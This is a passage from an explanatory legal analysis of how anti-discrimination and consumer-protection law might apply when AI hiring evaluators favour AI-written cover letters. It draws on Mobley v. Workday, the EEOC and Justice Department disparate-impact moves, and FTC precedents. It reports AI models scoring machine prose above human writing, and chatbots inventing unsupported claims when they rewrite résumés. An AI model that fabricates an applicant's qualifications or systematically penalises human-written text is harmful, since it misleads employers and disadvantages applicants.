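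The explanation is still useful, because the hospital will probably say that the groups differ in experience or education. The applicant's expert could have a chatbot rewrite the rejected letters without adding facts, then run them through the same software. If the gap between the groups closes, the wording caused it.

The hospital might also argue that applicants caused their own low scores by not using a chatbot. This argument has succeeded in similar cases. In *Garcia v. Spun Steak* (1993), a federal appeals court held that a meat company's rule requiring employees to speak only English at work had no disparate impact on bilingual workers, because they could easily comply and spoke Spanish by preference. A judge could take the same view of an applicant who has a free chatbot on their phone.

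There are two good replies. The hospital's applicants didn't know the rule, unlike the workers in *Spun Steak*. And Duke Power lost in *Griggs* even though its employees also had a way to meet the requirement, since the company offered to pay two-thirds of the tuition for those who wanted to finish high school.

### Does the letter score predict good work?

If the applicant proves a disparity, the hospital has to justify the score. Having hundreds of letters to sort is a reason to screen applicants, but it doesn't justify using this particular score. According to the EEOC guidance, the procedure must evaluate skills related to the particular job, not applicants' skills in general.

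The most direct evidence would come from a validation study. The hospital could have the software score every letter for a year, hire without looking at the scores, and then check whether clerks with higher scores did better work. If it studied only clerks hired using the threshold, it would learn nothing about people who scored below six. It would also have to repeat the study whenever the vendor switched to a new model, since the new model may score the same letters differently.

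Such a study might have succeeded when a good letter still took effort and skill. Galdin and Silbert measured how closely applications on Freelancer.com were tailored to the job posting. Before chatbots, employers were willing to pay noticeably more for workers who sent tailored applications, but not afterwards.

Their 19 percent drop in hires of high-ability workers comes from a simulation of this marketplace, in which employers also hired workers in the bottom fifth by ability 14 percent more often. It isn't a count of actual hires, so a court can't use it to determine how much a hospital loses. But it weakens the argument of an employer who relies on the old assumption that a better letter means a better candidate. An evaluator that favors AI-written prose makes the problem worse because it gives the most credit to the letters that took the least effort.

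The hospital's best answer is that its software measures how well a candidate matches the job. In the letter-only test by Pagan and colleagues, closeness in meaning to the job advertisement counted for nearly three times as much as any other feature. That sounds job-related, but it is easy to fake. In *Resume optimization with large language models disrupts candidate rankings in recruitment*, Pappalardo (2026) had models rewrite real résumés to suit a posting and then ranked them by similarity to it. A single rewrite replaced more than half of the top five candidates in a pool of 20, although the candidates themselves were the same.

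Much of the improvement came from invented material. Between 37 and 74 percent of the rewritten sentences contained something that the original résumé didn't support. Replacing or removing this material eliminated nearly all of the apparent gain in match, but more than a third of the original top five still lost their places. Checking applicants' facts would therefore not fix the ranking. Pappalardo used a simple similarity score as a stand-in for screening software. A language model that reads the whole application may be less affected by such rewriting, but the hospital would have to show that this is true of its own evaluator.

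An employer could also argue that using AI well is now part of the job, so an AI-written letter is a fair sample of the applicant's work. That is a serious argument for some jobs, but the hospital's software scores only the finished letter, so it can't distinguish an applicant who directed a chatbot skillfully and corrected its mistakes from one who pasted in its first answer. If the hospital wants clerks who are good with AI, it could give applicants a short purchasing task and an AI tool, and watch what they do.

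### Alternatives the hospital could use

Even if the hospital shows that letter scores have some value, the applicant can still win by identifying an alternative that works about as well and has less disparate impact. The comparison includes cost, so having a recruiter read every letter carefully wouldn't qualify.

Scoring the CV alone is the simplest option. The nine evaluators that Pagan and colleagues tested ranked candidates similarly, and adding a letter did not change how closely the rankings matched. The hospital would therefore have difficulty claiming that it needs the letters to tell candidates apart. But applicants can use a chatbot to polish a CV too, so this would reduce the problem without removing it. Replacing the letter with a few factual questions, such as which purchasing systems the applicant has used, would leave less room for style.

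The hospital could also choose a different evaluator, but it would gain more by changing what the evaluator sees. Pagan and colleagues calculated an index of how far each evaluator's rankings depended on which AI model had written the letter. When evaluators saw the CV as well as the letter, the index ranged from 6.3 for Gemini 3.5 Flash to 14.9 for DeepSeek V3.2, so a switch could more than halve it. When they saw only the letter, as the hospital's software does, the index ranged only from 9.6 to 11.2.

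Telling the evaluator to be fair is easy but unreliable. Xu and colleagues found that such an instruction helped some models much more than others, and that a panel of models worked better. Carrasco Farré notes in SMC España that in the November study of 35,280 résumés, asking for neutrality had almost no effect, while asking models to favor women raised women's scores by more than 20 percent.

That last instruction would also be illegal. Title VII forbids employers to adjust test scores or use different cut-offs on the basis of race, color, religion, sex or national origin, so the hospital can't close a gap by giving women an extra half point. It could give the half point to everyone who wrote unaided, because authorship isn't a protected ground, but it would first have to determine who did.

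The timing of a fix can also create legal risk. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the city of New Haven threw out the results of a firefighters' promotion exam because too few Black candidates had passed. The Supreme Court held that this was disparate treatment of the candidates who had done well, since the city lacked strong evidence that it would have lost a disparate-impact case. The hospital would be safer testing its software before using it than discarding the scores after seeing who passed.

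### The weaker rule for age

AI use differs most clearly by age, but the law protects age less strongly than the traits covered by Title VII. Age claims fall under the Age Discrimination in Employment Act of 1967 instead. The Supreme Court allowed disparate-impact claims under that statute in *Smith v. City of Jackson* (2005), but whether job applicants can bring them is disputed.

An employer can defeat an age claim by showing that it relied on a "reasonable factor other than age". In *Smith*, a city gave proportionally larger raises to police officers with less than five years' service, who were mostly younger. The city wanted to match starting pay in nearby forces, and the Court accepted that as reasonable. In an age case, it doesn't matter whether the employer could have reached the same goal with less harm to older workers, though that question might decide a Title VII case. *Meacham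 v. Knolls Atomic Power Laboratory* (2008) helps older workers a little by requiring the employer to prove that the factor was reasonable.

The hospital would argue that letter quality is a reasonable factor. The applicant would answer that the software didn't measure quality accurately. EEOC regulations support that answer to some extent. Under them, the relevant considerations include whether the factor is related to the employer's stated purpose, and whether the employer applied it accurately and fairly and assessed its effect on older workers. A hospital that switched the software on and never checked it would do badly on all of these. One that had tested the scores and found them moderately useful would probably win, even if scoring CVs alone would have been fairer to people over 40.

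### Indirect discrimination in Europe

Indirect discrimination claims in the EU and the UK follow similar steps, but the employer has to show that the practice is a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim. Courts consider alternatives when they assess this, since a practice that does more harm than necessary isn't proportionate. The same test applies to age, so an older applicant would have a stronger claim in the UK than in the US.

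European courts have no four-fifths rule. In *Seymour-Smith* (1999), the EU's Court of Justice asked whether a "considerably smaller percentage" of women than of men could satisfy a requirement, but said a smaller gap could be enough if it was persistent and relatively constant over a long period. Arithmetically, an evaluator with a fixed preference should produce a small but steady gap, at least until the vendor changes the model.

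British law also doesn't require a claimant to explain the gap. In *Essop v Home Office* (2017), civil servants had to pass a skills test before they could apply for promotion. The pass rate of ethnic minority candidates was about 40 percent of that of white candidates, and nobody knew why. The UK Supreme Court held that the claimants didn't have to show the reason. An applicant who showed a similar gap in letter scores could likewise leave any argument about machine style to the employer.

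Section 19A of the Equality Act, in force since January 2024, may matter even more for people who write without AI. It allows a claim by someone outside the protected group who suffers substantively the same disadvantage as its members. If the six-point threshold disadvantages people over 50 because fewer of them use chatbots, a 25-year-old who wrote unaided and lost the same points could argue that section 19A covers them. The 25-year-old would still have to prove the disadvantage to older applicants, and the hospital could still try to justify the threshold. No tribunal appears to have ruled on such a claim, but if one succeeded, anyone who had written their own letter could rely on it without belonging to the protected group.

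## Who can still bring a disparate-impact claim, and against whom

Title VII still allows disparate-impact claims, but the federal government no longer wants to bring them. In April 2025, President Trump signed an executive order telling the EEOC and the Justice Department to stop using the theory in civil rights enforcement, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*. That September, the EEOC told its staff to close complaints that relied on disparate impact alone. Rejected applicants now have to sue on their own or turn to the states.

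### The federal retreat

The EEOC has also begun to remove the data and guidance that support these claims. In July 2026 its commissioners voted 2–1 to propose ending the annual reports in which large employers break down their workforce by race and sex. The EEOC's chair, Andrea Lucas, argued that the reports might encourage employers to discriminate (Olson and Savage, 2026, *US civil rights agency moves to end demographic data collection*). Kalpana Kotagal, the only Democrat on the commission, accused the majority of "kneecapping" the commission's ability to protect workers. In October the commission voted to rescind its 2012 guidance on applicants with criminal records (Colvin, 2026, *EEOC votes to rescind Obama-era conviction and arrest record guidance*).

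The EEOC may make a bigger change by rescinding the 1978 Uniform Guidelines, the source of the four-fifths rule. It has sent the White House a proposal to do so, Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports. The White House was reviewing the proposal in October 2026, and no outcome appears to be public yet. AI–AI bias usually passes the four-fifths rule, so the hospital's applicant would lose little without it. Losing the guidelines' standards for validation studies would matter more, because they set out what evidence an employer needs to show that a score predicts good work.

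Even before the executive order, the EEOC had never sued over an employer's use of AI, according to Seyfarth Shaw's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026). But the agency can demand an employer's records while it investigates a complaint, and an applicant can demand them only by suing. Before suing under Title VII, an applicant must still file a complaint with the EEOC within 180 days of the rejection, or 300 days in states with their own enforcement agency.

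### The Justice Department's reading of Title VII

In February 2026 Lucas asked the Justice Department whether the EEOC's approach to disparate impact was constitutional. The department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on what the law means, answered on June 9 that it was not, in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026).

The office starts from the rule that the government may not discriminate by race or pressure anyone else to do so. An employer that fears a lawsuit over unequal results has a reason to adjust those results by race, as New Haven did when it threw out its firefighters' exam. The office therefore concludes that a law punishing unequal results alone would be unconstitutional. It saves Title VII's disparate-impact provision by reading it as a way to detect hidden intent, so that an employer is liable only if its practice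 reflects "a significant likelihood of intentional discrimination". The office relies heavily on *Louisiana v. Callais* (2026), in which the Supreme Court read part of the Voting Rights Act in a similar way.

*Griggs* is the main difficulty for this argument. The trial court found that Duke Power had no discriminatory intent, and the company still lost. The Office of Legal Counsel answers that there was at least a serious risk of intent, since the company introduced a new test on the day Title VII took effect. But the office also presumes that some practices are job-related, including aptitude tests and high-school graduation requirements, the kinds of requirement the Supreme Court struck down in *Griggs*. That presumption is also hard to reconcile with the 1991 statute, which made employers prove that a practice is job-related.

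A court could still accept much of the Justice Department's argument. In *Inclusive Communities* (2015), a housing case, the Supreme Court upheld disparate-impact claims but warned that they would raise serious constitutional questions if statistics alone were enough to establish liability. Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026) advises employers to expect challenges that use the department's arguments.

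Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact* notes that, for now, the opinion binds only the EEOC. It doesn't bind courts, and it leaves private and state-law claims in place, according to National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026). The table shows what would happen to the hospital's applicant if a court adopted the opinion.

| Issue | The 1991 statute | Office of Legal Counsel's reading | Result for the applicant |
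|---|---|---|---|
| Is the letter score job-related? | The hospital must prove it | Courts presume that selection procedures are, unless they have no plausible link to the job | Probably loses, because purchasing clerks write to suppliers |
| Does the score cause the disparity? | The applicant must prove it | The same, with specific facts already in the complaint | Difficult without access to the software |
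| Is there a better alternative? | Matters only if the hospital has justified the score | The applicant must always prove one that works equally well | Possible, because the hospital could score CVs alone |

The applicant's strongest argument is that the hospital could score only the CV. This alternative would cost nothing extra, and the experiments by Pagan and colleagues suggest that letters add little. But the Office of Legal Counsel would side with the employer whenever an alternative's cost or effectiveness is "reasonably debatable", and the hospital could probably find an expert to dispute one or the other.

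The intent requirement is worse for the applicant because AI–AI bias is accidental. Nobody at the hospital wanted software that prefers machine prose, let alone software that disadvantages one race or sex by doing so. The applicant would have a stronger case if the hospital learned of the disparity and refused a free fix. On the office's own reasoning, an employer's refusal of an equally good alternative suggests that it wanted the unequal result. Anyone who suspects the software could therefore benefit from writing to the hospital, with evidence and a proposed alternative, before suing.

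The opinion's rules also apply to religion, though plaintiffs seldom bring disparate-impact claims on that ground, as Religion Clause's *DOJ Opinion Says EEOC's Title VII Rules on Disparate Impact Are Unconstitutional* (2026) notes. The opinion leaves age claims aside in a footnote because, under the Constitution, courts don't review age classifications as strictly as racial ones. People's use of AI differs most clearly by age, so the opinion weakens age claims least, and those have the strongest statistical support.

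### Suing the vendor

The most important test of these claims is *Mobley v. Workday*. Workday sells recruitment software, which it says more than 11,500 organisations use. Derek Mobley is a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression. He says he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's system from 2017 onwards and that every employer turned him down. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. In 2023 he sued Workday instead of the employers.

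Anti-discrimination statutes cover employers and employment agencies, and Workday argued that a software company is neither. In January 2024 Judge Rita Lin dismissed Mobley's first complaint because it didn't show that Workday helped find workers for employers, as an agency does. She let him try again with other theories, according to Proskauer's *Judge Grants Workday, Inc.'s Motion to Dismiss*.

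Lin accepted one of them in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024). The federal statutes define "employer" to include an employer's agent, and she held that a vendor can be an agent if employers delegate a traditional hiring function to it, such as rejecting candidates. She asked Workday's lawyer to imagine a vendor that secretly programmed its tool to reject graduates of historically Black colleges. The lawyer conceded that an employer who didn't know couldn't be liable for intentional discrimination. Lin reasoned that if vendors weren't liable either, nobody would be.

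Lin also limited who counts as an agent. If an employer uses a spreadsheet to sort applicants by birth date and remove everyone over 40, the company that made the spreadsheet program isn't the employer's agent, because the program has no part in deciding whom to hire. The hospital's software vendor looks more like Workday than the spreadsheet company, because its product evaluates the letters. The vendor would point out that the hospital chose the six-point threshold, but the hospital didn't control why one letter scored 5.5 and another 6.3.

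The developer, whose general-purpose model produces the scores, is harder to classify. The preference for AI prose probably comes from the model, but no hospital delegated any hiring to the developer, which may not know that a vendor uses the model to score letters. On Lin's reasoning, the developer would probably escape liability unless it marketed the model for screening applicants. It could therefore have the least legal reason to fix the bias, even though it is the firm best able to do so.

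Lin dismissed Mobley's claim that Workday discriminated on purpose but let the disparate-impact claims go ahead. Mobley argued that Workday knew about the effects of its tools, but under the case law that binds Lin's court, knowing about a disparity isn't the same as intending it. A vendor could therefore know about the published experiments on AI–AI bias, change nothing, and still not be liable for disparate treatment.

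One trial judge made these rulings, which decide only whether the claims may proceed. No court has yet found that Workday's software discriminates, and the case is not about writing style. It helps the hospital's applicant because a claim against a vendor can combine applicants from many employers. One hospital may need several years to collect enough applications for a statistically significant result, while a vendor's customers together might receive that many in a week.

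### From one plaintiff to 15,000

In May 2025 Lin allowed Mobley to notify other applicants over 40 and invite them to join his age claim, a procedure called a collective action. Labor and Employment Law Insights reports that employers had rejected about 1.1 billion applications through Workday's system in the period covered. Workday objected that its customers use the software differently and that applicants' qualifications differ. Lin answered that all the applicants' claims shared the same central question of whether the recommendation system disadvantages people over 40 (US District Court for the Northern District of California, *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification*, 2025).

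The order describes one of the tools, Candidate Skills Match, which extracts skills from the job posting and the applicant's materials, compares them, and reports the match as "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". A tool like this might still react to AI wording, because chatbots are good at repeating a posting's vocabulary, but style can affect a list of skills less than it can affect a score for a whole letter.

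More than 15,000 people have joined. On November 10, 2026, Workday asked Lin to break up the group and to refuse the plaintiffs' separate request for nationwide classes based on race, sex, age and disability. Workday says that two companies built the three disputed features using different data, that each customer decides whether to switch them on, and that there is no evidence its AI scored the people who joined (Bot Mutiny, *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action*, 2026). Lin will hear the arguments on March 9, 2027 (Mills, *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*, 2026).

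A claim over AI–AI bias would face stronger versions of the same objections, because customers of a vendor like Talenteria can choose their own model, and the size of the bias depends on the model and on whether it is given a CV. The claimants would do best to limit the group to people whose letters the same model scored with similar instructions.

### Can job applicants bring age claims?

The Age Discrimination in Employment Act forbids an employer to "limit, segregate, or classify his employees" in a way that deprives "any individual" of job opportunities or harms "his status as an employee" because of age. This sentence is the basis for disparate-impact claims under the Act, and courts disagree about whether it protects outside job applicants.

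Two federal appeals courts have held that job applicants can't bring disparate-impact claims under the federal age-discrimination statute. In *Villarreal v. R.J. Reynolds* (2016), a tobacco company told recruiters to look for sales staff two or three years out of college and to avoid people with eight to ten years in sales. In *Kleber v. CareFusion* (2019), a 58-year-old lawyer applied for a job limited to people with no more than seven years' experience. Both courts reasoned that "any individual" in the statute must mean someone who already has "status as an employee". The *Kleber* court added that Congress amended the matching provision of Title VII in 1972 to include job applicants but never did the same for the age statute.

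The opposing argument also relies on the text. AARP, which campaigns for older Americans, told Lin's court that "any individual" naturally includes applicants, according to Law360's *AARP Backs Disparate Impact Theory In AI Hiring Bias Suit*. The narrow reading leads to an odd result, protecting a 58-year-old who asks to transfer within a company but not one who applies for the same job from outside.

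In March 2026 Lin sided with the applicants. HR Dive (2026) reports that she found the EEOC's longstanding view persuasive, which could help Workday if the EEOC changes that view. In July she refused to let Workday appeal the point immediately, writing that an appeal would not "materially advance" the end of the case (Mealey's, *Interlocutory Appeal Denied In AI Hiring Age Bias Collective Lawsuit*, 2026).

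An older applicant's rights therefore depend on where the suit is filed. *Kleber* is binding in Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin, and *Villarreal* in Alabama, Florida and Georgia. A 60-year-old in Chicago couldn't bring this claim in a local federal court but could join the nationwide group in California, at least while Lin's ruling stands.

### State civil-rights law

State law matters more as federal agencies withdraw, and several states have recently confirmed that their own laws cover disparate impact by software.

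California's regulations on automated decisions in employment, which took effect in October 2025, treat a firm that screens applicants for an employer as the employer's agent, including one that uses software. Employers must keep the data from automated-decision systems for four years, which helps a claimant who discovers the bias late. California also has a much stricter test for justifying a practice than the Justice Department does. The hospital would have to show California that scoring letters this way was necessary to run safely and efficiently, while the department would accept a practice that was merely helpful.

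*Mobley* may extend California's law well beyond the state. In June 2026 Lin allowed claims under it to proceed because the plaintiffs said Workday designs and runs its screening tools from its California headquarters. She relied on *Raines v. U.S. Healthworks* (2023), a case about a firm that carried out medical checks for employers. In that case, California's Supreme Court held that a business acting as an employer's agent can be directly liable for its own part in hiring, though it didn't decide whether the firm was liable. Maatman, Brown and Underwood warn in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* that companies running hiring tools from California may be liable even when applicants live and apply for jobs elsewhere. An applicant at a hospital in Ohio might therefore be able to sue a California vendor under California law without showing that the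 hospital did anything wrong.

An amendment to the Illinois Human Rights Act (HB 3773), in force since January 2026, forbids employers to use AI in recruitment or hiring in a way that has the effect of discriminating on a protected ground. Employers must also give notice that they use AI for these purposes. The amendment mentions neither intent nor a business-necessity defence, though courts may decide that the defence still applies. It gives the 60-year-old in Chicago a claim against the employer, which *Kleber* would block under federal law. It is less useful against a vendor because it applies to employers.

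New Jersey's civil rights agency adopted detailed disparate-impact rules in December 2025. They cover automated hiring tools as well as housing, credit and contracts. The rules on contracts could matter to the seller of sewing machines, whom employment law doesn't cover. But an AI assistant's recommendation of a rival's machine may not count as a refusal to contract, and the seller would still need evidence that the assistant disadvantages sellers of a particular race, sex or other protected group.

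Since October 2026, according to Mills, Connecticut has barred employers from using AI as a defence to a discrimination claim, so a hospital there can't defend itself by saying the software made the decision. Under the AI law Texas passed in 2025, however, disparate impact alone isn't enough to prove intent to discriminate.

State disparate-impact laws are also at some risk. The April 2025 executive order told the attorney general to consider whether federal law or the Constitution overrides them. If the Supreme Court accepted the argument that disparate-impact liability forces employers to discriminate by race, the same reasoning would threaten state laws, because the Fourteenth Amendment binds states too. Age claims would again be the least vulnerable to that argument.

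### What the applicant can find out

An applicant has to allege specific facts before a court will order anyone to hand over evidence. Mobley had more than 100 rejections, some sent in the middle of the night. Lin contrasted Mobley's complaint with an earlier one in which a worker relied only on his own dismissal, which was too little to suggest a pattern. The hospital's applicant has a single rejection and would have to find others who wrote their own letters and were rejected. Published research can help, since precedent in the US District Court for the Northern District of California allows plaintiffs to cite studies of similar practices to support causation. But the experiments on AI–AI bias show a penalty for human-written text, so the applicant would also need some reason to think the penalty falls harder on a protected group.

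A plaintiff who gets past this stage may still have trouble obtaining the data. In May 2026, a magistrate judge in *Mobley* ruled that Workday could withhold data from its bias tests because its lawyers had selected that data to give legal advice. The plaintiffs also couldn't get Workday's customers' applicant records from Workday, because its contracts give the customers control of those records (CDF Labor Law, 2026). Some customers had told the plaintiffs to ask Workday, according to Maatman, Brown and Underwood in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*.

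The plaintiffs did win access to Workday's reports on the race and sex of its own workforce. Workday uses the same tools to hire its staff, so these reports could show whether it knew of possible disparities. The reports include the annual ones that the EEOC now proposes to abolish.

California's regulations may make bias tests harder to keep secret, because they make evidence of testing, or the lack of it, relevant to a claim or defence. A vendor that wants credit for careful testing would probably have to disclose the results. In *Mobley*, the judge held that Workday didn't waive its right to keep the data secret merely by saying publicly that it tests for bias.

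Even complete records might not reveal AI–AI bias. The hospital's files could contain all the letters and scores and each applicant's race, sex and age, but they wouldn't show who had used a chatbot unless the hospital had asked. If the scores of older and younger applicants differed, both sides would probably look first at work history or qualifications to explain the gap. A bias audit by race and sex would miss this bias if people who write unaided were spread evenly across those groups.

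The hospital knows little more than the applicant. Its recruiter sees a score of 5.5 and has no reason to think that the same facts in a chatbot's words would have scored 6.3. The hospital could find the difference by rescoring rewritten letters, but it would do so only if it already suspected the problem. The applicant receives a standard rejection email and may never learn that there was a score, but the deadline for a federal complaint normally starts to run when that email arrives.

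## Consumer protection: unfair and deceptive practices

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act forbids "unfair or deceptive" commercial practices whoever the victims are. A case under it therefore doesn't have to connect the hospital applicant's unaided letter to a protected ground, as a claim under anti-discrimination law does. Section 5 covers developers and vendors as well as the businesses that use their software.

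However, only the Federal Trade Commission can enforce Section 5, so the applicant can't sue under it and can only file a complaint, which the agency may not act on. Most states have similar laws that allow private suits, some with extra conditions. California's Unfair Competition Law, for example, allows them only by people who have lost money or property. A rejected applicant may have lost neither, but someone who bought a chatbot subscription to get past the software has at least spent money.

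### What the FTC could reach

Selbst and Barocas (2023), in *Unfair Artificial Intelligence*, argue that the FTC can address AI discrimination that civil rights laws miss because those laws cover only particular decisions, such as hiring and lending, by particular kinds of organisation. The Regulatory Review's *How the FTC Could Regulate Algorithmic Discrimination* (2024) gives their example of a phone whose facial recognition works less well for some demographic groups. The FTC could act against the phone's maker even though nobody has refused these customers a job or a loan. Upturn (2022) likewise told the FTC that civil rights laws often don't cover all the companies involved in discrimination. Judge Lin's ruling in *Mobley* has since narrowed that gap for vendors, though probably not for developers.

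The FTC also has practical advantages over a rejected applicant. It can demand a company's records before it sues, it doesn't need to assemble a class of victims, and it has to prove only that a practice is likely to injure people. These advantages would be useful against AI–AI bias because the people it harms can't see it.

Selbst and Barocas suggest that the FTC copy its approach to data security. For two decades, it has sued companies that failed to protect customers' data and published the settlements, which other companies treat as a guide to what the law requires. A company can be liable for not taking reasonable precautions, even if it meant no harm. For AI–AI bias, a reasonable precaution might be to run matched human-written and AI-written letters through the software before selling it.

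The FTC brought a similar case in 2023, when it accused the pharmacy chain Rite Aid of using facial recognition that wrongly flagged customers as shoplifters, more often in mostly Black and Asian neighbourhoods. The FTC also alleged that Rite Aid hadn't tested the system's accuracy before using it. The settlement banned the company from using facial recognition for security for five years.

Critics object that unfairness doesn't include discrimination. The Regulatory Review's *Fighting Discrimination from Unfair Algorithms* (2023) describes a 2022 case in which the FTC accused a car dealership group of charging Black and Latino customers higher interest markups and fees than similar white customers. Two commissioners dissented, and Selbst and Barocas predicted that business groups would use the dissent in court. In 2023, a federal judge in Texas ruled against the Consumer Financial Protection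 Bureau, which had tried to treat discrimination as unfair under a statute with almost the same wording. The judge applied the major questions doctrine, under which an agency needs clear permission from Congress to claim a power of great economic or political importance.

The FTC could avoid much of this objection by not calling AI–AI bias discrimination. It could instead describe the evaluator as a faulty product that keeps people from getting jobs for an irrelevant reason. But it would then lose some support from Selbst and Barocas, who argue that a biased tool can cause substantial injury by damaging a group's social standing. Few people would think less of someone for writing their own cover letter. The FTC may also cite established public policy as evidence of unfairness, but while there is a long-standing policy against race discrimination, there is none against preferring AI-written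 text. In *LabMD v. FTC* (2018), a federal appeals court suggested that an unfairness case must rest on a policy found in the Constitution, a statute or earlier court decisions. The FTC could reply that Congress's definition of unfairness includes no such requirement.

### Who is the consumer?

Congress wrote the definition of an unfair practice into 15 U.S.C. 45(n) in 1994. The practice must cause, or be likely to cause, substantial injury to consumers that they can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. It isn't obvious that an applicant or seller counts as a consumer when an AI system disfavors their human-written text.

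Consumer protection law may cover the applicant even though they haven't bought anything from the hospital or its vendor. In *FTC v. Neovi* (2010), fraudsters drew money from strangers' bank accounts using a website that let people print cheques without properly checking who owned the account. The court counted those strangers as injured consumers although they had never used the site. The FTC has also protected workers. In 2021 Amazon paid $61.7 million to settle FTC charges that it had kept tips meant for its delivery drivers, and in 2025 the agency set up a task force on labour markets whose targets include deceptive job advertising. The FTC could therefore treat job applicants as consumers, though a vendor would certainly contest it.

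The FTC may lack authority over the hospital itself. Its authority over corporations generally covers only those that operate for profit, and many American hospitals do not. The same limit excludes most universities, including the one whose review team passed over the scholar's paper. The FTC would have to bring a case against the firm that sold the software.

Being a business doesn't automatically rule out a claim by the seller of sewing machines. The FTC treats small businesses as consumers when someone cheats them as customers, for example by selling them worthless marketing services. If the seller paid a marketplace to list the machines and its assistant then rated their descriptions lower, the seller could complain as a customer. But if a chatbot found the listing on the open web, the seller lost business to a rival without buying anything, which is closer to a competition complaint.

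The shopper fits the definition best. Suppose the seller asks $140 for a machine and the rival asks $155 for the same model in the same condition. If the assistant recommends the more expensive machine because of the rival's prose, the shopper loses $15.

### Is the injury substantial?

A small loss can be substantial if enough people suffer it. In *Orkin Exterminating v. FTC* (1988), a pest-control company raised the annual fee for about 207,000 customers whose contracts promised that it would never rise. Each customer lost little, but the company collected more than $7 million, and the court held that this was substantial. A million shoppers who each overpaid by $15 would together lose about twice that. The FTC would first have to prove that the wording of a product description can outweigh a $15 price difference. The experiments by Laurito and colleagues can't establish this because they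 compared two descriptions of the same item.

Losing a job because of the bias is a serious injury, but it is hard to say how many applicants this has happened to. The gate tax, the money people spend on AI tools to avoid the bias, is easier to add up. If 200,000 people who would rather write their own letters each paid $20 for a month's chatbot subscription, they would spend $4 million.

Many would use a free chatbot instead, so their tax could be close to zero, or even negative if the chatbot saved them time. Others would need time to check the draft for invented claims, which Pappalardo found to be common in AI-rewritten résumés. Lost time can count as an injury. In *Neovi*, the court counted the effort victims spent getting their money back, even when their banks repaid them in full. But under the FTC's 1980 policy statement on unfairness, emotional and other subjective harm normally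 isn't enough, so an applicant couldn't rely on disliking the chatbot's style or feeling that the letter was no longer their own.

### Can applicants avoid it?

Under *Orkin*, consumers can avoid an injury in advance only if they have both reason to expect it and a means of avoiding it. The vendor's best defence is that anyone can open a free chatbot, which gives applicants the means. But the hospital never told them that unaided letters score lower, and The Regulatory Review points out that people may not even know an algorithm is involved.

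This reply gets weaker as news of the bias spreads. The hospital could defeat it by stating on the application form, "Our software tends to give higher scores to letters written with AI." Applicants could then avoid the low score by paying the gate tax. Disclosure would therefore weaken a claim about lost jobs while pushing more people to pay the tax.

The FTC could answer that the gate tax is itself an injury that applicants can't avoid, because they must either pay it or accept a lower score. This argument is logical, but it would also apply to interview clothes and train tickets, and nobody calls those costs unfair practices. To distinguish the gate tax, the FTC would have to show that the vendor created the cost for no good reason and that applicants couldn't escape it by applying elsewhere. If most hospitals use evaluators with the same preference, an applicant who wants a hospital job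 can't escape it.

The defence is much weaker for a blind applicant whose screen reader doesn't work with chatbots, or for one whose religion forbids them, because these applicants can't use the remedy that most people can.

Shoppers can check a recommendation before they buy, and most say they do, but they won't find the cheaper machine without a separate search. A vendor would argue that expecting one more search is reasonable. The FTC would answer that people use a shopping assistant to avoid searching.

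### Do the benefits outweigh it?

Whether the benefits outweigh the harm depends on how the FTC defines the practice. If the practice is AI screening, the benefits are large, because employers fill vacancies sooner and at lower cost. If it is AI screening that rewards machine prose, the only benefits that count are those that would be lost if the preference were removed. Selbst and Barocas favour the narrower approach. In their view, the overall benefit of a product doesn't excuse harm from one of its features, and in discrimination cases the FTC has required that the harm be strictly necessary to achieve the benefit.

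On that approach, the vendor would have trouble defending the preference, since it could easily leave cover letters out of the score. It might argue that the preference encourages clearer letters, which recruiters do like. But the hospital has the same number of jobs to fill however well people write, so when one applicant pays for a better score, another loses a place. If everyone pays, nobody gains an advantage, and the only result is more polished letters from which recruiters learn less about the applicants.

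Overall, the applicant's claim is weakest on avoidability and the shopper's on proof of injury.

### "Merit-based" and "bias-free"

A deception claim can avoid these problems because it depends on what a company has told people. Free Press (2026) notes in comments to the FTC that the agency has to show a material claim or omission that was likely to mislead reasonable consumers, but not that it actually misled anyone. The FTC doesn't have to prove intent either, and it expects companies to have evidence for a factual claim before they make it.

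Sayyed (2026), in separate comments, lists four recent cases about what AI products can do.

| Company | Claim | What the FTC alleged |
|---|---|---|
| DoNotPay | Its "robot lawyer" could replace a human one | It never tested whether the service worked as well as a lawyer |
| Evolv | Its scanners found weapons and ignored harmless items | They missed some weapons and flagged harmless belongings |
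| IntelliVision | Its facial recognition had "zero gender or racial bias" | It had no adequate evidence for this |
| Workado | Its detector identified AI-written text with 98 percent accuracy | Tests on general text found 53 percent |

Workado sold the kind of tool that an applicant might use to prove they wrote their own letter, but on general text it was little more accurate than chance.

IntelliVision is the closest precedent for a vendor that advertises "bias-free" ranking. Andrew Ferguson, then a commissioner and later the FTC's chair, wrote that a company that leaves "bias" undefined must be able to support every reasonable interpretation. The vendor would argue that people who read "bias-free" think of race and sex, not of a preference for chatbot prose. That argument is plausible. A vendor that advertised "zero gender or racial bias" would have made no claim about writing style.

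"Merit-based" is a more promising basis for a deception claim, because it implies that a higher score means a better candidate. If the same applicant gets 5.5 with a letter written unaided and 6.3 with one written by a chatbot, the score reflects something other than the applicant's merit. The vendor could reply that good writing is a merit, or that the phrase is sales talk too vague to be false. A specific claim such as "our score predicts job performance" would be easier to disprove.

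A vendor's advertising misleads mostly employers. The FTC can still act, as it did against Evolv, whose customers included schools, but this affects who benefits. The hospital might get out of its contract, but the applicant would still have been rejected. The vendor could also comply by deleting the phrase from its website without changing the software.

The FTC does not have to respond to a complaint. In 2024 the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) asked it to investigate the consultancy Aon for marketing hiring tests as "bias free." The ACLU said the tests disadvantaged some disabled people and racial minorities. The FTC does not appear to have taken any public action.

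### The FTC's position in late 2026

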